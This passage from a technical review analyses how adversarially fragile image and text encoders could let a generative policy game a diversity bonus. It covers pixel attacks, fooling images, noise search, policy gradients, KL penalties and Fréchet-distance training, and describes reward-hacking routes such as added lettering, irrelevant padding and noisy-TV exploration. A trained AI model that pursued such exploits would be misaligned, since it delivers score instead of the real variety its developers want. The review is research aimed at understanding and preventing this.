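| DreamSim | 96.2 | 46.3 | 16.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| LipSim | 85.6 | 82.9 | 79.8 | 72.2 | 61.8 |

Guessing would score 50%, so at a budget of 1.0 the attack reversed most of DreamSim's correct answers. DreamSim had the highest score before the attack and one of the lowest after it, so agreement with people on ordinary images did not protect it. DreamSim combines three networks, but it resisted the attack less well than DINO alone. When a metric combines several embeddings, an attacker can concentrate on the weakest one.

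Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, attacked a wider range of metrics, including two versions of LPIPS, which compares images using the internal features of an image classifier. They used small image patches from BAPPS, a dataset of human judgements about distorted images. Each item in BAPPS has a reference and two distorted versions of it. Ghildyal and Liu kept the 12,227 items on which all five human judges agreed, then altered the version closer to the reference until the metric ranked it as more distant than the other. The attack took up to 30 steps and changed no pixel by more than 1.5% of the brightness range.

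Among the items that each metric had ranked correctly, the attack reversed 78% of the rankings by LPIPS with AlexNet, an early image classifier, and 88% with VGG, a deeper one. It reversed only 21% for DISTS, a metric designed to tolerate small differences in texture. It also reversed 24% for plain pixel-by-pixel distance, which uses no neural network. Some of the reversals must therefore come from items where the two versions were nearly tied, so the reversal rates somewhat overstate how far the attack moved the distances.

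DISTS looked much weaker against a different attack, so we can't infer much about a metric's resistance to one attack from its resistance to another. Changing a single pixel reversed 67% of the correct rankings by DISTS and 82% of the correct rankings by LPIPS with AlexNet. The patches were only 64 by 64 pixels, so one pixel counted for more than it would in a full-sized picture.

Ghildyal and Liu tested whether images that fool one encoder also fool others. They slightly shifted parts of images to fool LPIPS with AlexNet, then gave the same images to other metrics. This flipped only 6% of correct rankings for LPIPS with VGG and 6% for DISTS. Adding 20 steps of projected gradient descent, still aimed only at AlexNet, raised those rates to 43% for VGG and 33% for DISTS. A held-out encoder would have exposed most of these attacks, but stronger optimisation against the first encoder produced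 more that fooled both.

Larger encoders are not necessarily safer. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) compared three sizes of DINOv2 in a system that detects faulty products, under attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The smallest version, with 22 million parameters, was the most robust, scoring 6 to 13 points higher than the two larger ones at recognising faulty images. The paper suggests this is because deeper networks amplify small changes more as they pass from layer to layer. The system included its own defence, so the ranking may not hold for the encoders alone.

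All these attackers had full control of the pixels, and most had access to the encoder's gradients. A policy has to generate the pattern itself, and these attacks don't show whether training would lead it to do so. But a policy that earns a diversity bonus has no budget ε, because the bonus doesn't require its outputs to stay close to an original image.

### A limit on false diversity

It is possible to build an encoder for which small changes have a provably small effect. A function f is 1-Lipschitz if its output never moves further than its input:

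|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |x − y| for all x and y

Suppose that the embeddings also have length one. For an image x and a change δ of l2 size e, the squared distance between the two embeddings is

|f(x + δ) − f(x)|² = 1 + 1 − 2 f(x + δ) · f(x) = 2d

where d is their cosine distance. The left side is at most e², so

d ≤ e²/2

For an encoder with this property, a change of size 0.1 can create a distance of at most 0.005, and a change of size 1 can create a distance of at most 0.5. The attack on DreamSim created a mean distance of 0.6 with changes of size 1, so DreamSim doesn't have this property.

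Ghazanfari and colleagues prove that when an image changes by e, its distance to a second image changes by at most e. For small changes, this limit is much looser than the limit on the image's distance from its own original. At e = 0.1, the image can move at most 0.005 from its original but up to 0.1 further from another image.

A diversity bonus compares outputs with each other, and a policy can alter all of them. Suppose that it produces n copies of one picture, each with a different change of size e. Every embedding then has a cosine similarity of at least c = 1 − e²/2 with the original embedding, so the sum of the n embeddings has a length of at least nc. By the formula for the mean pairwise distance, D is at most

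n(1 − c²)/(n − 1) = n/(n − 1) · (e² − e⁴/4)

This holds for e up to √2. For four copies, the limit is 0.013 at e = 0.1, 0.31 at e = 0.5 and 1.0 at e = 1. At e = 1, the bound allows the four embeddings to be mutually perpendicular, which gives the maximum Vendi score of 4. A real 1-Lipschitz encoder may never come close to these limits, but the guarantee is only useful for very small changes.

The bound also does nothing to limit trivial variation, such as the coloured frames in the hypothetical dog pictures. A frame 10 pixels wide around a 224 by 224 image covers 8,560 pixels. If each of their colour values changes by half the brightness range, the l2 size of the change is about 80, and the bound allows any encoder distance. Two different photographs are usually just as far apart in pixel values, so the bound leaves plenty of room for real variation too.

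### How LipSim and R-LPIPS resist attacks

LipSim gets its guarantee from its architecture. Each layer is 1-Lipschitz, so the whole chain is too, and a last step that scales the embedding to length one preserves this property. Ghazanfari and colleagues first trained the network to imitate DreamSim's embeddings on ImageNet. They then fine-tuned it on the human choices in NIGHTS with a loss that rewards a wide margin between the two options, which makes the choice harder to overturn.

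LipSim gives up some accuracy on unaltered images in exchange for robustness. It agreed with people on 85.6% of those images, compared with 96.2% for DreamSim, but still agreed with them 79.8% of the time under an attack with a budget of 1.0. When the researchers attacked its distances directly with the same budget, the distances between the altered copies and their originals stayed well below the permitted 0.5.

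The guaranteed results are weaker than the measured ones. A choice between two variations is provably safe from image changes up to a size equal to its margin divided by the distance between the variations' embeddings. At a size of 0.14, 63% of choices were both correct and provably safe, but at 0.42 only 11% were. Training for a wider margin raised that 11% to 23% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 82.9%.

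R-LPIPS uses adversarial training and offers no guarantee. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, trained the metric on BAPPS while an attacker altered one of the two distorted images at every step:

minimise over the metric's weights [ maximise over δ [ error in predicting the human choice ] ]

R-LPIPS was trained on the most misleading versions of its training images. The R-LPIPS paper also attacked the features of ordinary LPIPS directly to show their weakness, changing each pixel value by up to 5% of the brightness range. The LPIPS distance between nearly every image and its altered copy exceeded 0.5, a level that earlier work associates with a visible difference. The R-LPIPS distances for the same copies were very small. They grew when the attack targeted R-LPIPS itself, but stayed well below 0.5.

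The added robustness reduced agreement with people only slightly, from 69.8% to 69.2% averaged over the six types of distortion in BAPPS. Most of the loss was on traditional distortions such as blur and noise. But the gain in robustness on the same test was also small. When an attack could change each pixel value in one distorted image by up to 8 brightness steps, agreement was 59.9% for LPIPS and 62.4% for R-LPIPS.

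R-LPIPS did much worse in a later test. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) attacked the reference image instead, using 100 steps and allowing half as much change per pixel. R-LPIPS's agreement with people on BAPPS fell to 7%, perhaps partly because it was trained only on changes to one of the distorted images.

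### Robust versions of CLIP and DINO

Making an encoder robust to attacks need not reduce its accuracy. Croce and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary encoders on ImageNet against attacks that change each pixel value by up to 4 brightness steps. One of their methods, FARE, needs no labels. It penalises the distance between the original encoder's embedding of a clean image and the new encoder's embedding of the attacked version, which keeps the new embeddings close to the original ones even under attack. The other method, TeCoA, trains CLIP to assign attacked images to the right ImageNet category.

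The table gives the percentage agreement with people on NIGHTS, without an attack and under two kinds of attack.

| Metric | No attack | 4 steps per pixel value | l2 budget of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| DINO | 90.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| DINO with FARE | 90.9 | 72.2 | 73.2 |
| CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6 | 74.3 | 66.1 |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.5 |
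| LipSim, wide margin | 85.1 | 32.8 | 53.1 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 |

The robust encoders agreed with people more often than the originals did, even on unaltered images. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses fine, meaningless patterns and leaves features such as shape, which people also rely on. After fine-tuning on human choices, CLIP with FARE reached 95.3%, close to DreamSim, and still scored 85.6% under the per-pixel attack. A gradient-free attack did no better, so hard-to-follow gradients alone don't explain the robustness.

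However, the robust encoders became less accurate at classifying ordinary images. They have presumably lost some distinctions between categories, which is another case of excess invariance. A bonus for varied dog breeds could therefore work less well even if one for varied poses worked better. The robust encoders were also much less resistant on BAPPS, where the same attacks reduced those in the table to between 6% and 27%. On NIGHTS, a sufficiently large change defeated them completely.

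Another of their experiments is closer to what an optimiser does when nothing limits how much it can change an image. Starting from a plain grey image, they adjusted the pixels until the embedding resembled that of a chosen photograph. The result was meaningless noise with ordinary CLIP and a recognisable picture of the right subject with the robust version. These are selected examples, and each search aimed at one target, whereas a diversity bonus rewards only distance. Still, they suggest that following a robust encoder's gradients is more likely to change what an image depicts than following ordinary CLIP's.

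Developers can also clean up the encoder's input without changing the encoder. *Dithering Defense* (2026) applies this idea to DINOv2 and to SigLIP, an image encoder similar to CLIP that sits frozen inside a larger vision-language model. Dithering reduces the number of colour levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, which disrupts finely tuned patterns. Like the Lipschitz bound, it targets tiny changes, so it would not remove a coloured frame.

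### What moves a sentence embedding

Text has no direct equivalent of an imperceptible pixel change. An attacker has to replace, add or remove whole tokens (words or word fragments), and people can usually see the result. Trivial variation is therefore the more obvious danger. Chen and colleagues saw this in maths answers padded with irrelevant material.

Simple arithmetic shows why padding pays. Many sentence encoders compute a vector for each token and average them. Suppose that the n tokens of an answer have the average vector a and that m added tokens have the average vector b. The embedding of the whole text is then

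(n·a + m·b)/(n + m)

If a and b have equal length and are perpendicular, the padding moves the embedding by a cosine distance of 1 − n/√(n² + m²). Two copies of the same answer with unrelated padding are a cosine distance of m²/(n² + m²) apart.

| Length of padding | Distance from the unpadded answer | Distance between two padded copies |
|---|---|---|
| Half the answer | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Same as the answer | 0.29 | 0.50 |
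| Three times the answer | 0.68 | 0.90 |

The shorter the answer, the less unrelated text a policy needs to add to raise the distance. A policy that gives the same one-line reply four times can reach a mean distance of 0.5 by adding a different unrelated line to each. Actual distances will often be smaller than the table's idealised values, because real encoders calculate each token's vector in the context of the whole text, and even unrelated texts usually have somewhat similar embeddings.

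Making an answer longer does not necessarily raise its diversity bonus. If the embedding is a plain average of word vectors, repeating the answer word for word leaves it unchanged. Encoders also have a maximum input length, and if the system truncates longer answers, differences after the cutoff don't affect the bonus.

Word order raises the opposite problem. If the token vectors ignored context, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would have identical embeddings. Modern encoders take position into account, but they may still place two sentences with the same words close together when their meanings are opposed. The bonus would then be small despite a real difference in meaning.

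Whether a policy can raise its diversity bonus by switching languages depends on how the encoder was trained. Developers of multilingual encoders often train them to place translations close together, so answering in French instead of English should earn little. An encoder trained mainly on English may not place them close together, so a policy might collect the bonus by translating one answer into several languages, even though this would give someone asking for story ideas nothing new.

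In long texts, a change that readers care about can barely affect the distance. Suppose two stories each have 20 equally long sentences and differ only in the last, which reveals a different murderer. Under the same assumptions as before, with n = 19 and m = 1, their distance is 1/362, or about 0.003. Adding an unrelated line to each of two identical one-line answers would produce a distance about 180 times as large.

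## Which encoder weaknesses an optimiser can reach

An encoder's weakness matters only if the optimiser can produce the inputs that trigger it. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack on encoders, edits every pixel and follows the encoder's exact gradient. A generative model has to generate the images itself, and during training it may receive no information about the encoder except the scores. The table compares the main ways of raising a diversity bonus.

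| Route | What the optimiser learns from the encoder | Outputs it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Editing pixels directly | The slope of the score for every pixel, or only the score | Any image |
| Training a generator's weights by backpropagation | The slope of the score for every weight | Anything the generator can learn to draw |
| Searching a frozen generator's input noise | The slope of the score for every noise value | Anything the frozen generator can draw, however unlikely |
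| Policy gradients on images | One score per sampled image or group | Images the policy already samples, then gradual departures from them |
| Policy gradients on text | One score per sampled text or group | In principle any string of tokens, in practice strings the policy samples |
| An agent exploring an environment | One score per observation | Only the views that the environment offers |

### Free pixels and fooling images

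An optimiser that edits pixels directly can produce any image, but without gradients it may not find the ones that exploit a network. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that AlexNet would confidently assign to each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Their evolutionary algorithm, MAP-Elites, used only AlexNet's confidence scores. It kept an archive of the highest-scoring image found for each category. At each step it copied an image from the archive, altered the copy at random and replaced the stored image in every category where the copy scored higher.

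The goal resembles that of a diversity bonus, because filling the archive requires a different image for each category the frozen network distinguishes. People could not recognise most of the images, although the researchers had hoped they would.

"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" compared two ways of representing images that were evolved to raise AlexNet's confidence. In the first, every pixel had its own colour values, which started as random static and mutated independently. After 20,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence was 21.6%, although 45 categories had an image that scored at least 99%. In the second, a small network calculated each pixel's colour from its position, using functions such as sine waves and bell curves. A single mutation could change the whole picture, and the pictures tended to be symmetrical or repetitive. Median confidence reached 88.1% after 5,000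 generations, slightly above the 86.7% that AlexNet gave to real photographs it classified correctly.

The second representation favours a much narrower range of images, yet it made AlexNet easier to fool, because a random search could find the right regular pattern far more easily than the right arrangement of static. A search that used gradients could find the static too. Nguyen and colleagues started from a nearly uniform image, used the gradient to adjust every pixel, and reached 99.99% confidence in 20 example categories. The resulting images were again mostly unrecognisable.

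So favouring smooth, regular pictures isn't enough to make a generator safe. The representation could produce recognisable pictures, since visitors to the Picbreeder website had used it to breed them by choosing the ones they liked. The algorithm didn't have to produce such pictures, because a few telltale features were enough. Its starfish combined the orange of the animal with the blue of water, and its baseball was red stitching on a white background.

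Many of these images also fooled networks that weren't used in the search. When two networks differed only in their random starting weights, the second gave the same label to 64% of the images evolved for the first. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, the figure was about 19%, still far above the 0.1% expected by chance. When the search used the average score of three networks, it still found fooling images with at least 90% confidence for 231 categories.

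An art exhibition at the University of Wyoming accepted a selection of the fooling images and gave them an award that only 21% of submissions received, even though the images failed as pictures of named objects. Some of the images do look like their category once a viewer has been told what it is.

The same group then used this kind of search to make images for their own sake, in a project called Innovation Engines. *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines* (Lehman, Risi and Clune, 2016) describes many of the images as creative depictions of real objects. It says the project won the award, but the earlier paper identifies the exhibited works as its own fooling images.

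Lehman and colleagues extended the method to three-dimensional objects. The algorithm multiplied the network's confidence values from six viewing angles, so a candidate needed high confidence from every angle to score well. They asked 23 people to rank three images by how well each resembled a named category. One had a high confidence score for that category, one scored about 0.2, and one had a high score for a different category. People generally ranked the images in the same order as the network, and the image with a high score for a different category never came first in the combined rankings.

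The network's score therefore tracked something people could see. But the study drew its questions from categories where the search had succeeded, and it told people which category to look for. It didn't test whether they would recognise the objects unprompted or find the whole collection varied. Some of the gains came from superficial cues. Letting the background colour evolve raised the scores, and many objects appeared in several copies because repetition increased the network's confidence.

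### Gradients passed through a generator

Backpropagation can carry the encoder's gradient into a generator. If S is the diversity score, e the embedding, x the image and θ the generator's weights, the chain rule gives

∂S/∂θ = ∂S/∂e · ∂e/∂x · ∂x/∂θ

The middle factor is the gradient that an attacker uses to alter pixels. The last factor limits how the optimiser can use that gradient, because the generator must be able to produce the change. Training a generator to match real images in a frozen feature space uses gradients in this way.

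The generator uses the same weights for every picture, which makes a false diversity score harder to learn. Adding one fixed pattern to every picture would tend to move the embeddings in similar directions without spreading them apart. To spread them, the generator would have to learn to turn different input noise into different patterns. This is possible, and the gradient points towards it if it raises the score fastest.

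The generator's design also limits which weaknesses an optimiser can reach. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces 16,384 numbers, and a decoder turns them into the 786,432 colour values of a 512 by 512 picture. As long as the decoder stays fixed, the generator cannot produce most patterns of pixel noise, though an optimiser may still be able to use some of those it can produce to exploit the encoder.

An optimiser can instead leave the weights alone and use the gradient to change the input noise. Harrington and colleagues do this to find varied sets of images, while other researchers do it to raise the score of a single image. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes failures of an earlier method, Direct Noise Optimization (DNO). When DNO maximised an aesthetic score for the prompt "generate an image of a fly", the picture scored highly but no longer showed a fly. When rewarded for darkness,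 DNO produced almost black pictures that left out details in the prompt, such as a white cat.

The weights never changed, so the original generator could draw all these pictures, but it would almost never have drawn them from random noise. Simple selection is much safer in this respect, because choosing the best of 50 random samples can make any given picture at most 50 times as likely, whereas a gradient search has no such limit.

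DNO already tries to keep the noise close to what random sampling would produce. Zhai and colleagues argue that this can't be enough, because a tiny change to the noise can produce a very different picture. Their own method, MIRA, penalises the change in the output instead. It adds to the loss β times the expected value of

Σₜ σₜ² · (|s(xₜ | z₀)|² − |s(xₜ | z)|²)

Here z₀ is the original noise, z is the optimised noise and σₜ² is the variance at denoising step t. The vector s is the generator's estimate of the direction in which the partly denoised image xₜ becomes more probable. The sum is used in place of the KL divergence between the two distributions of images, which is too hard to compute.

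The difference used in place of the KL divergence can be negative, which a true KL divergence never is, and lowering it improves the search objective. Zhai and colleagues attribute the small negative values they measured to sampling error, and leave for future work how closely the formula tracks the real divergence.

The better evidence comes from measurements outside the loss. Measured by CMMD, a distance between image collections, DNO's pictures were 0.281 from the original generator's and MIRA's were 0.063. In a study on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 100 participants preferred MIRA's pictures to DNO's in 80% of comparisons, but the figure was only 56% in a separate study on the larger SDXL. MIRA also reached lower rewards than DNO, as expected if some of DNO's reward was false.

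Gradient search gains most when ordinary samples rarely score well. When MIRA and best-of-50 sampling had the same running time, GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred MIRA on 53% of prompts for the aesthetic reward and 80% for the darkness reward. A diversity bonus may be more like the darkness reward, since four random samples seldom score near its maximum. A noise search could then raise the bonus a lot, both through real variety and through strange pictures.

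### Policy gradients that see only a score

A policy gradient doesn't use the encoder's slope at all. It averages the following quantity over sampled outputs:

A(x) · ∇ log π(x)

Here ∇ log π(x) is the change in the weights that would make x more likely. The encoder affects only the advantage A(x), a single number for each output.

This makes precise pixel patterns much harder to find. Suppose an optimiser tries 256 small random changes to a 224 by 224 image and combines them according to their scores. Even if the scores are exact, the cosine similarity between its gradient estimate and the true gradient is only about √(256/150,528), or 0.04. A real policy faces a harder task because its samples also differ in pose, colour and background. These differences usually affect the score much more than faint noise does, so the policy should learn to exploit them first.

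*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used DDPO, an early method of this kind, to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 on several single-image rewards, with 256 samples per round and no KL penalty. One reward was an aesthetic score calculated from frozen CLIP embeddings. Training on this reward turned the policy's naturalistic animals into artistic drawings, a visible change of style that people might well like.

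Another reward was the size of the image file after JPEG compression. The policy first added sharp edges and fine noise, and eventually produced nothing but noise. So policy gradients can reach high-frequency noise, at least when almost any noise raises the reward. Each small increase in noise made the file larger, so the policy could improve gradually. But an adversarial pattern needs a particular arrangement of noise, and most arrangements of the same strength add almost no reward.

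The clearest exploit of a neural network involved writing. The prompts asked for a certain number of animals. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each picture, and the reward measured how well the description matched the prompt. The policy learned to write something like the number instead of drawing the right number of animals. One picture had "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. If an encoder responds to lettering as strongly as LLaVA did, a policy could game a diversity bonus with four pictures of nearly identical dogs, each with a different word on it.

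A policy can learn to do something on a prompt that it never did there before training. The original model never succeeded at drawing "a dolphin riding a bike", and Black and colleagues think that training on this prompt alone would probably have failed for lack of any reward. The model learned to draw it after training on many animals and activities together. An exploit could spread in the same way, from a prompt where it sometimes occurs by accident to prompts where it never does.

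The researchers avoided the worst results by choosing by eye the last checkpoint before the images deteriorated. In one experiment, they trained on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, and tracked the separate aesthetic score as a check. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 reward queries. None of the DDPO rewards measured diversity, so these runs don't show whether a policy gradient would find imperceptible noise that raises a diversity bonus.

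### What a KL penalty makes expensive

DDPO had no KL penalty, and adding one changes which exploits are worth learning. A real diversity bonus depends on the whole group, but the effect is easiest to see with a simplified bonus r(x) that depends on one output, as if the rest of the group stayed fixed. Written as sums, the KL-penalised objective is

Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π_ref(x)), subject to Σ π(x) = 1

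*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the best policy with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the condition that the probabilities add up to one. Adding λ(Σ π(x) − 1) and setting the derivative with respect to π(x) to zero gives

r(x) − β(log π(x) − log π_ref(x) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(x) gives

π(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) · exp(λ/β − 1)

This is Liu and colleagues' formula, with exp(λ/β − 1) in place of 1/Z. For two outputs a and b, that constant cancels:

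π(a)/π(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

With β = 0.1, a bonus of 1 multiplies an output's probability, relative to that of an output with no bonus, by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief and the exponential of the reward as new evidence. An output that is extremely improbable under the reference model therefore needs very strong evidence to become likely.

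Suppose the reference model puts stray lettering on one picture in 10,000, and pictures with lettering get a bonus of 1 while all others get 0. Under the best policy, about 69% of pictures have lettering. If the exploit is instead a precise noise pattern with a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰, its probability rises only to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so nobody would ever see it.

*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that outputs with equal rewards keep their reference proportions. So if both exploits are available and earn the same bonus, the lettering stays more common than the noise pattern by the same ratio as before training. The noise pattern would have to earn 3.7 more at β = 0.1 to become as frequent, which is impossible if the bonus is a cosine distance, since that can't exceed 2.

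A precise pattern can be very improbable under the reference model. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that the model's pixel values vary independently around each picture, following a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of one brightness step, or 1/255. Adding a fixed pattern of l2 size ε then adds a KL divergence of ε²/(2σ²). For ε = 1, the size that moved DreamSim's embeddings by 0.6, this is about 32,500. A bonus of 1 outweighs the resulting KL penalty only if β is below 0.00003. In real pictures, neighbouring pixels vary together, so a pattern that looks like ordinary texture or lighting would add much less KL divergence. The penalty therefore again favours changes that the model already makes.

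The argument weakens quickly as β falls. At β = 0.01, a bonus of 1 multiplies the odds by about 3 × 10⁴³, enough to make even the 10⁻²⁰ pattern dominate if no more common exploit earns as much. That pattern would be as frequent as the lettering if it earned just 0.37 more. At β = 0, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the objective no longer depends on the original model. The only remaining protection is that the optimiser may never find the exploit.

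The penalty can also be weaker than its setting suggests, because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation but doesn't rescale the penalty. Dividing by a standard deviation of 0.05 multiplies differences in reward by 20, so a β of 0.1 acts roughly like a β of 0.005. The penalty is therefore weakest relative to the reward in groups whose scores barely differ.

Under a real diversity bonus, a useful exploit also needs many different versions. If every picture carried the same lettering, the lettering would no longer set any of them apart, and the bonus would fall. Words and irrelevant remarks have almost endless versions, all of which the reference model can already produce.

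Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Image as Its Own Reward* that a large KL penalty restricts learning and a small one doesn't prevent reward hacking. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore, the average score rose from 21.70 to 22.82 with standard GRPO, but only to 21.84 with a KL penalty. On a reward for legible lettering, accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.91 without the penalty and to 0.80 with it.

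### A fixed DINO reward and an updated one

Mao and colleagues also tested whether updating the reward during training makes it harder to exploit. In one run, the reward was the cosine similarity between the DINO embeddings of the generated image and a reference image. In the other, they trained a small classifier on DINOv2 features to distinguish reference images from the policy's, and the policy received a higher reward when the classifier labelled its images as reference images. They updated the classifier ten times for each policy update but kept DINOv2 frozen.

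Experts compared images from the two policies on 100 prompts. They preferred the policy trained with the updated reward in 66% of comparisons for quality and 75% for aesthetics. They also preferred it to the original model, including in 72% of comparisons for aesthetics.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating the classifier, because the classifier scored small patches of each image as well as the whole, while the similarity reward gave one number for the whole image. A fixed classifier that used the same patches might have done just as well. The results also don't show whether the fixed similarity reward made the images worse than the original model's, so they are weak evidence that the policy hacked that reward.

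Updating should still help against adversarial variation, because a classifier on top of DINOv2 can learn to detect a change that moves an image's embedding far from those of the reference images. Nguyen and colleagues similarly retrained AlexNet with an extra category for fooling images, and its median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images in the new category, so it had partly learned to reject a style. Retraining did not protect a network that reads handwritten digits, which evolved images could still fool after 15 rounds.

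Mao and colleagues treat generated images that outscore the reference images as a warning sign of reward hacking. Their training curves show this pattern throughout, so the expert judgements are better evidence that the images improved. The experts didn't judge variety, and both rewards favour images that resemble reference data. A diversity bonus only rewards outputs for differing from each other, so it gives the policy more freedom to produce odd images.

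### Text and exploring agents

A language model chooses whole tokens, so it can't follow a gradient continuously from one text to another. Attackers can use an encoder's gradients to find promising token swaps, but GRPO uses only the scores of texts that the policy has sampled. However, the policy can write any string, and the KL penalty on each string is easy to estimate.

Suppose that a particular string of 20 unusual tokens moves the embedding a long way, and that the reference model gives each token a probability of 1 in 10,000. Always adding this string raises the KL divergence by about 184, which is a penalty of 18.4 in reward at β = 0.1. Even if a million different strings worked equally well, the penalty would still be 17. Now suppose that the reference model adds an irrelevant but fluent remark to one answer in 1,000. Adding one every time raises the KL divergence by only 6.9, a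 penalty of 0.69. A bonus of 1 would exceed the penalty for the remarks but not for the unusual strings, which fits the padding that Chen and colleagues saw in maths answers.

An exploring agent has less control over the encoder's input, because the environment produces the images and the agent only chooses where to look. It can't add a noise pattern to what it sees. But if developers reward it for reaching views whose embeddings are far from those of earlier views, it may find something that keeps changing by itself. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the example of a curious agent that finds a television showing random static and never leaves.

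A frozen encoder may solve the original version of the problem, because the bonus soon disappears if the encoder gives all static similar embeddings. A television that changes channels is harder. Its pictures really differ, and a good encoder should place them far apart, so the agent collects the bonus without exploring anything. Comparing each view with the agent's whole history helps only if the programmes eventually repeat.

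A KL penalty gives little protection here, because it applies to the agent's actions and not to what appears on the screen. If the reference policy presses the remote control on one step in ten, pressing it on every step gives a KL divergence of 2.3 nats per step. At β = 0.1, this reduces the reward by 0.23 per step, while each new channel could earn close to 1.

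## Image generators trained to match real images in a frozen feature space

Several methods published in 2026 train an image generator by backpropagation to match real photographs in a frozen encoder's feature space. They optimise a coverage term, so they don't test a pure diversity bonus. But they put frozen encoders under heavy optimisation pressure, and scoring the images with other encoders shows how much of the improvement carries over. Many of these methods use the Fréchet distance, which most researchers had previously used only for evaluation.

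### The Fréchet distance

Let μ_r and Σ_r be the mean and covariance of the real images' embeddings, and μ_g and Σ_g those of the generated images. The Fréchet distance is

FD = |μ_r − μ_g|² + tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With Inception-V3 features, researchers call it the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It has long been the standard score for image generators, and lower is better. However, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, found that it can contradict human raters.

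For a single feature with means m and standard deviations s, the formula becomes

FD = (m_r − m_g)² + (s_r − s_g)²

Suppose the real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A collapsed generator with the right mean but half the spread scores 0.25. It can reach a perfect score of 0 by adding unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 0.87, because the variances then add up to 1. New breeds and poses would supply that variation, but so would coloured frames or faint noise, as long as the encoder responds to them.

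The distance combines quality and spread in one number. A generator with the right spread also scores 0.25 if a slight blur on every picture shifts its mean by 0.5, as does one with the right mean but 1.5 times the real spread. The Fréchet distance is a coverage term because it penalises that extra spread, which a pure diversity bonus would reward.

Pooling many categories can hide repetition. Suppose four fifths of the variance along a feature comes from differences between categories. A generator that repeats one typical picture per category keeps that share of the variance. Its standard deviation is √0.8, or 0.89, so it scores only 0.011.

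Matching the mean and covariance doesn't require many different outputs either. With one feature, a generator that produces only the values −1 and 1, equally often, already scores 0. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, prove a version for any number of features. If the real covariance has r nonzero eigenvalues λᵢ with eigenvectors uᵢ, a distance of 0 takes only the 2r points

μ_r ± √(tr Σ_r) · uᵢ, each with probability λᵢ/(2 tr Σ_r)

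They then used these points as targets for an attack on Inception's 2,048 features. They started with 4,096 copies of one picture and adjusted each copy's pixels to bring its embedding close to one of the points. FID, which here measures the distance between the copies and a varied collection of photographs, fell to 11.2% of its starting value, although the changes were invisible until the researchers magnified them 100 times.

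Berthet and colleagues propose a stricter distance, also called MIND. It projects both sets of embeddings onto a random direction, sorts the two lists of values and averages the squared gaps between values of the same rank. Averaging over many directions gives the sliced Wasserstein distance, which is 0 only if the two distributions are identical. Under the same attack, MIND fell to 31.1% of its starting value. The stricter distance made the attack less effective, but it still depended on an encoder that the attack could fool.

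### How FD-loss trains a generator

FID needs a large sample, which makes it awkward to optimise. Researchers usually compute it from 50,000 images, and backpropagating through that many at once would take far too much memory. FD-loss, a training method from April 2026, gets round this by using a large sample for the statistics and a small one for the gradient:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the real training images' embeddings once.
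2. Generate 50,000 images with the original generator and store the statistics of their embeddings.
3. At each training step, generate 1,024 new images and blend their statistics into the stored ones, giving the stored values a weight of 0.999 and the new ones 0.001.
4. Calculate the Fréchet distance between the real statistics and the blended ones.
5. Backpropagate through the new images only, update the generator and return to step 3. The encoder stays fixed.

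The developers tested FD-loss on pMF-B, a 118-million-parameter generator that draws a picture of a requested ImageNet category in one step. Training on Inception features raised its FID from 3.31 to 3.84 when they calculated the statistics from the current batch alone, but lowered it to 0.81 when they used the running average. Real ImageNet photographs held out for validation score 1.68, so by FID the generator's pictures were closer to the training photographs than other real photographs were.

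Something other than gaming could partly explain a score below 1.68. Inception learned its features from ImageNet's training photographs, so it may respond to them slightly differently from unseen photographs, and a generator trained to match the training photographs could benefit from that difference. Such a score is a reason to check the generator with other encoders, but it doesn't prove that the pictures are bad.

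### What other encoders measured

Raw Fréchet distances from different encoders have different scales. The developers of FD-loss therefore divide each one by the distance for real validation images:

ratio = FD(generated, training) / FD(validation, training)

Real validation images score 1 with every encoder. The multi-encoder ratio is the average over six encoders: Inception, DINOv2, CLIP, ConvNeXt, MAE and SigLIP2. ConvNeXt is a newer image classifier, MAE was trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and SigLIP2 is a successor to SigLIP.

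The table shows results for pMF-B. Each row is a separate training run, and each column from Inception to CLIP gives the ratio measured with that encoder.

| Trained on | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No FD-loss | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
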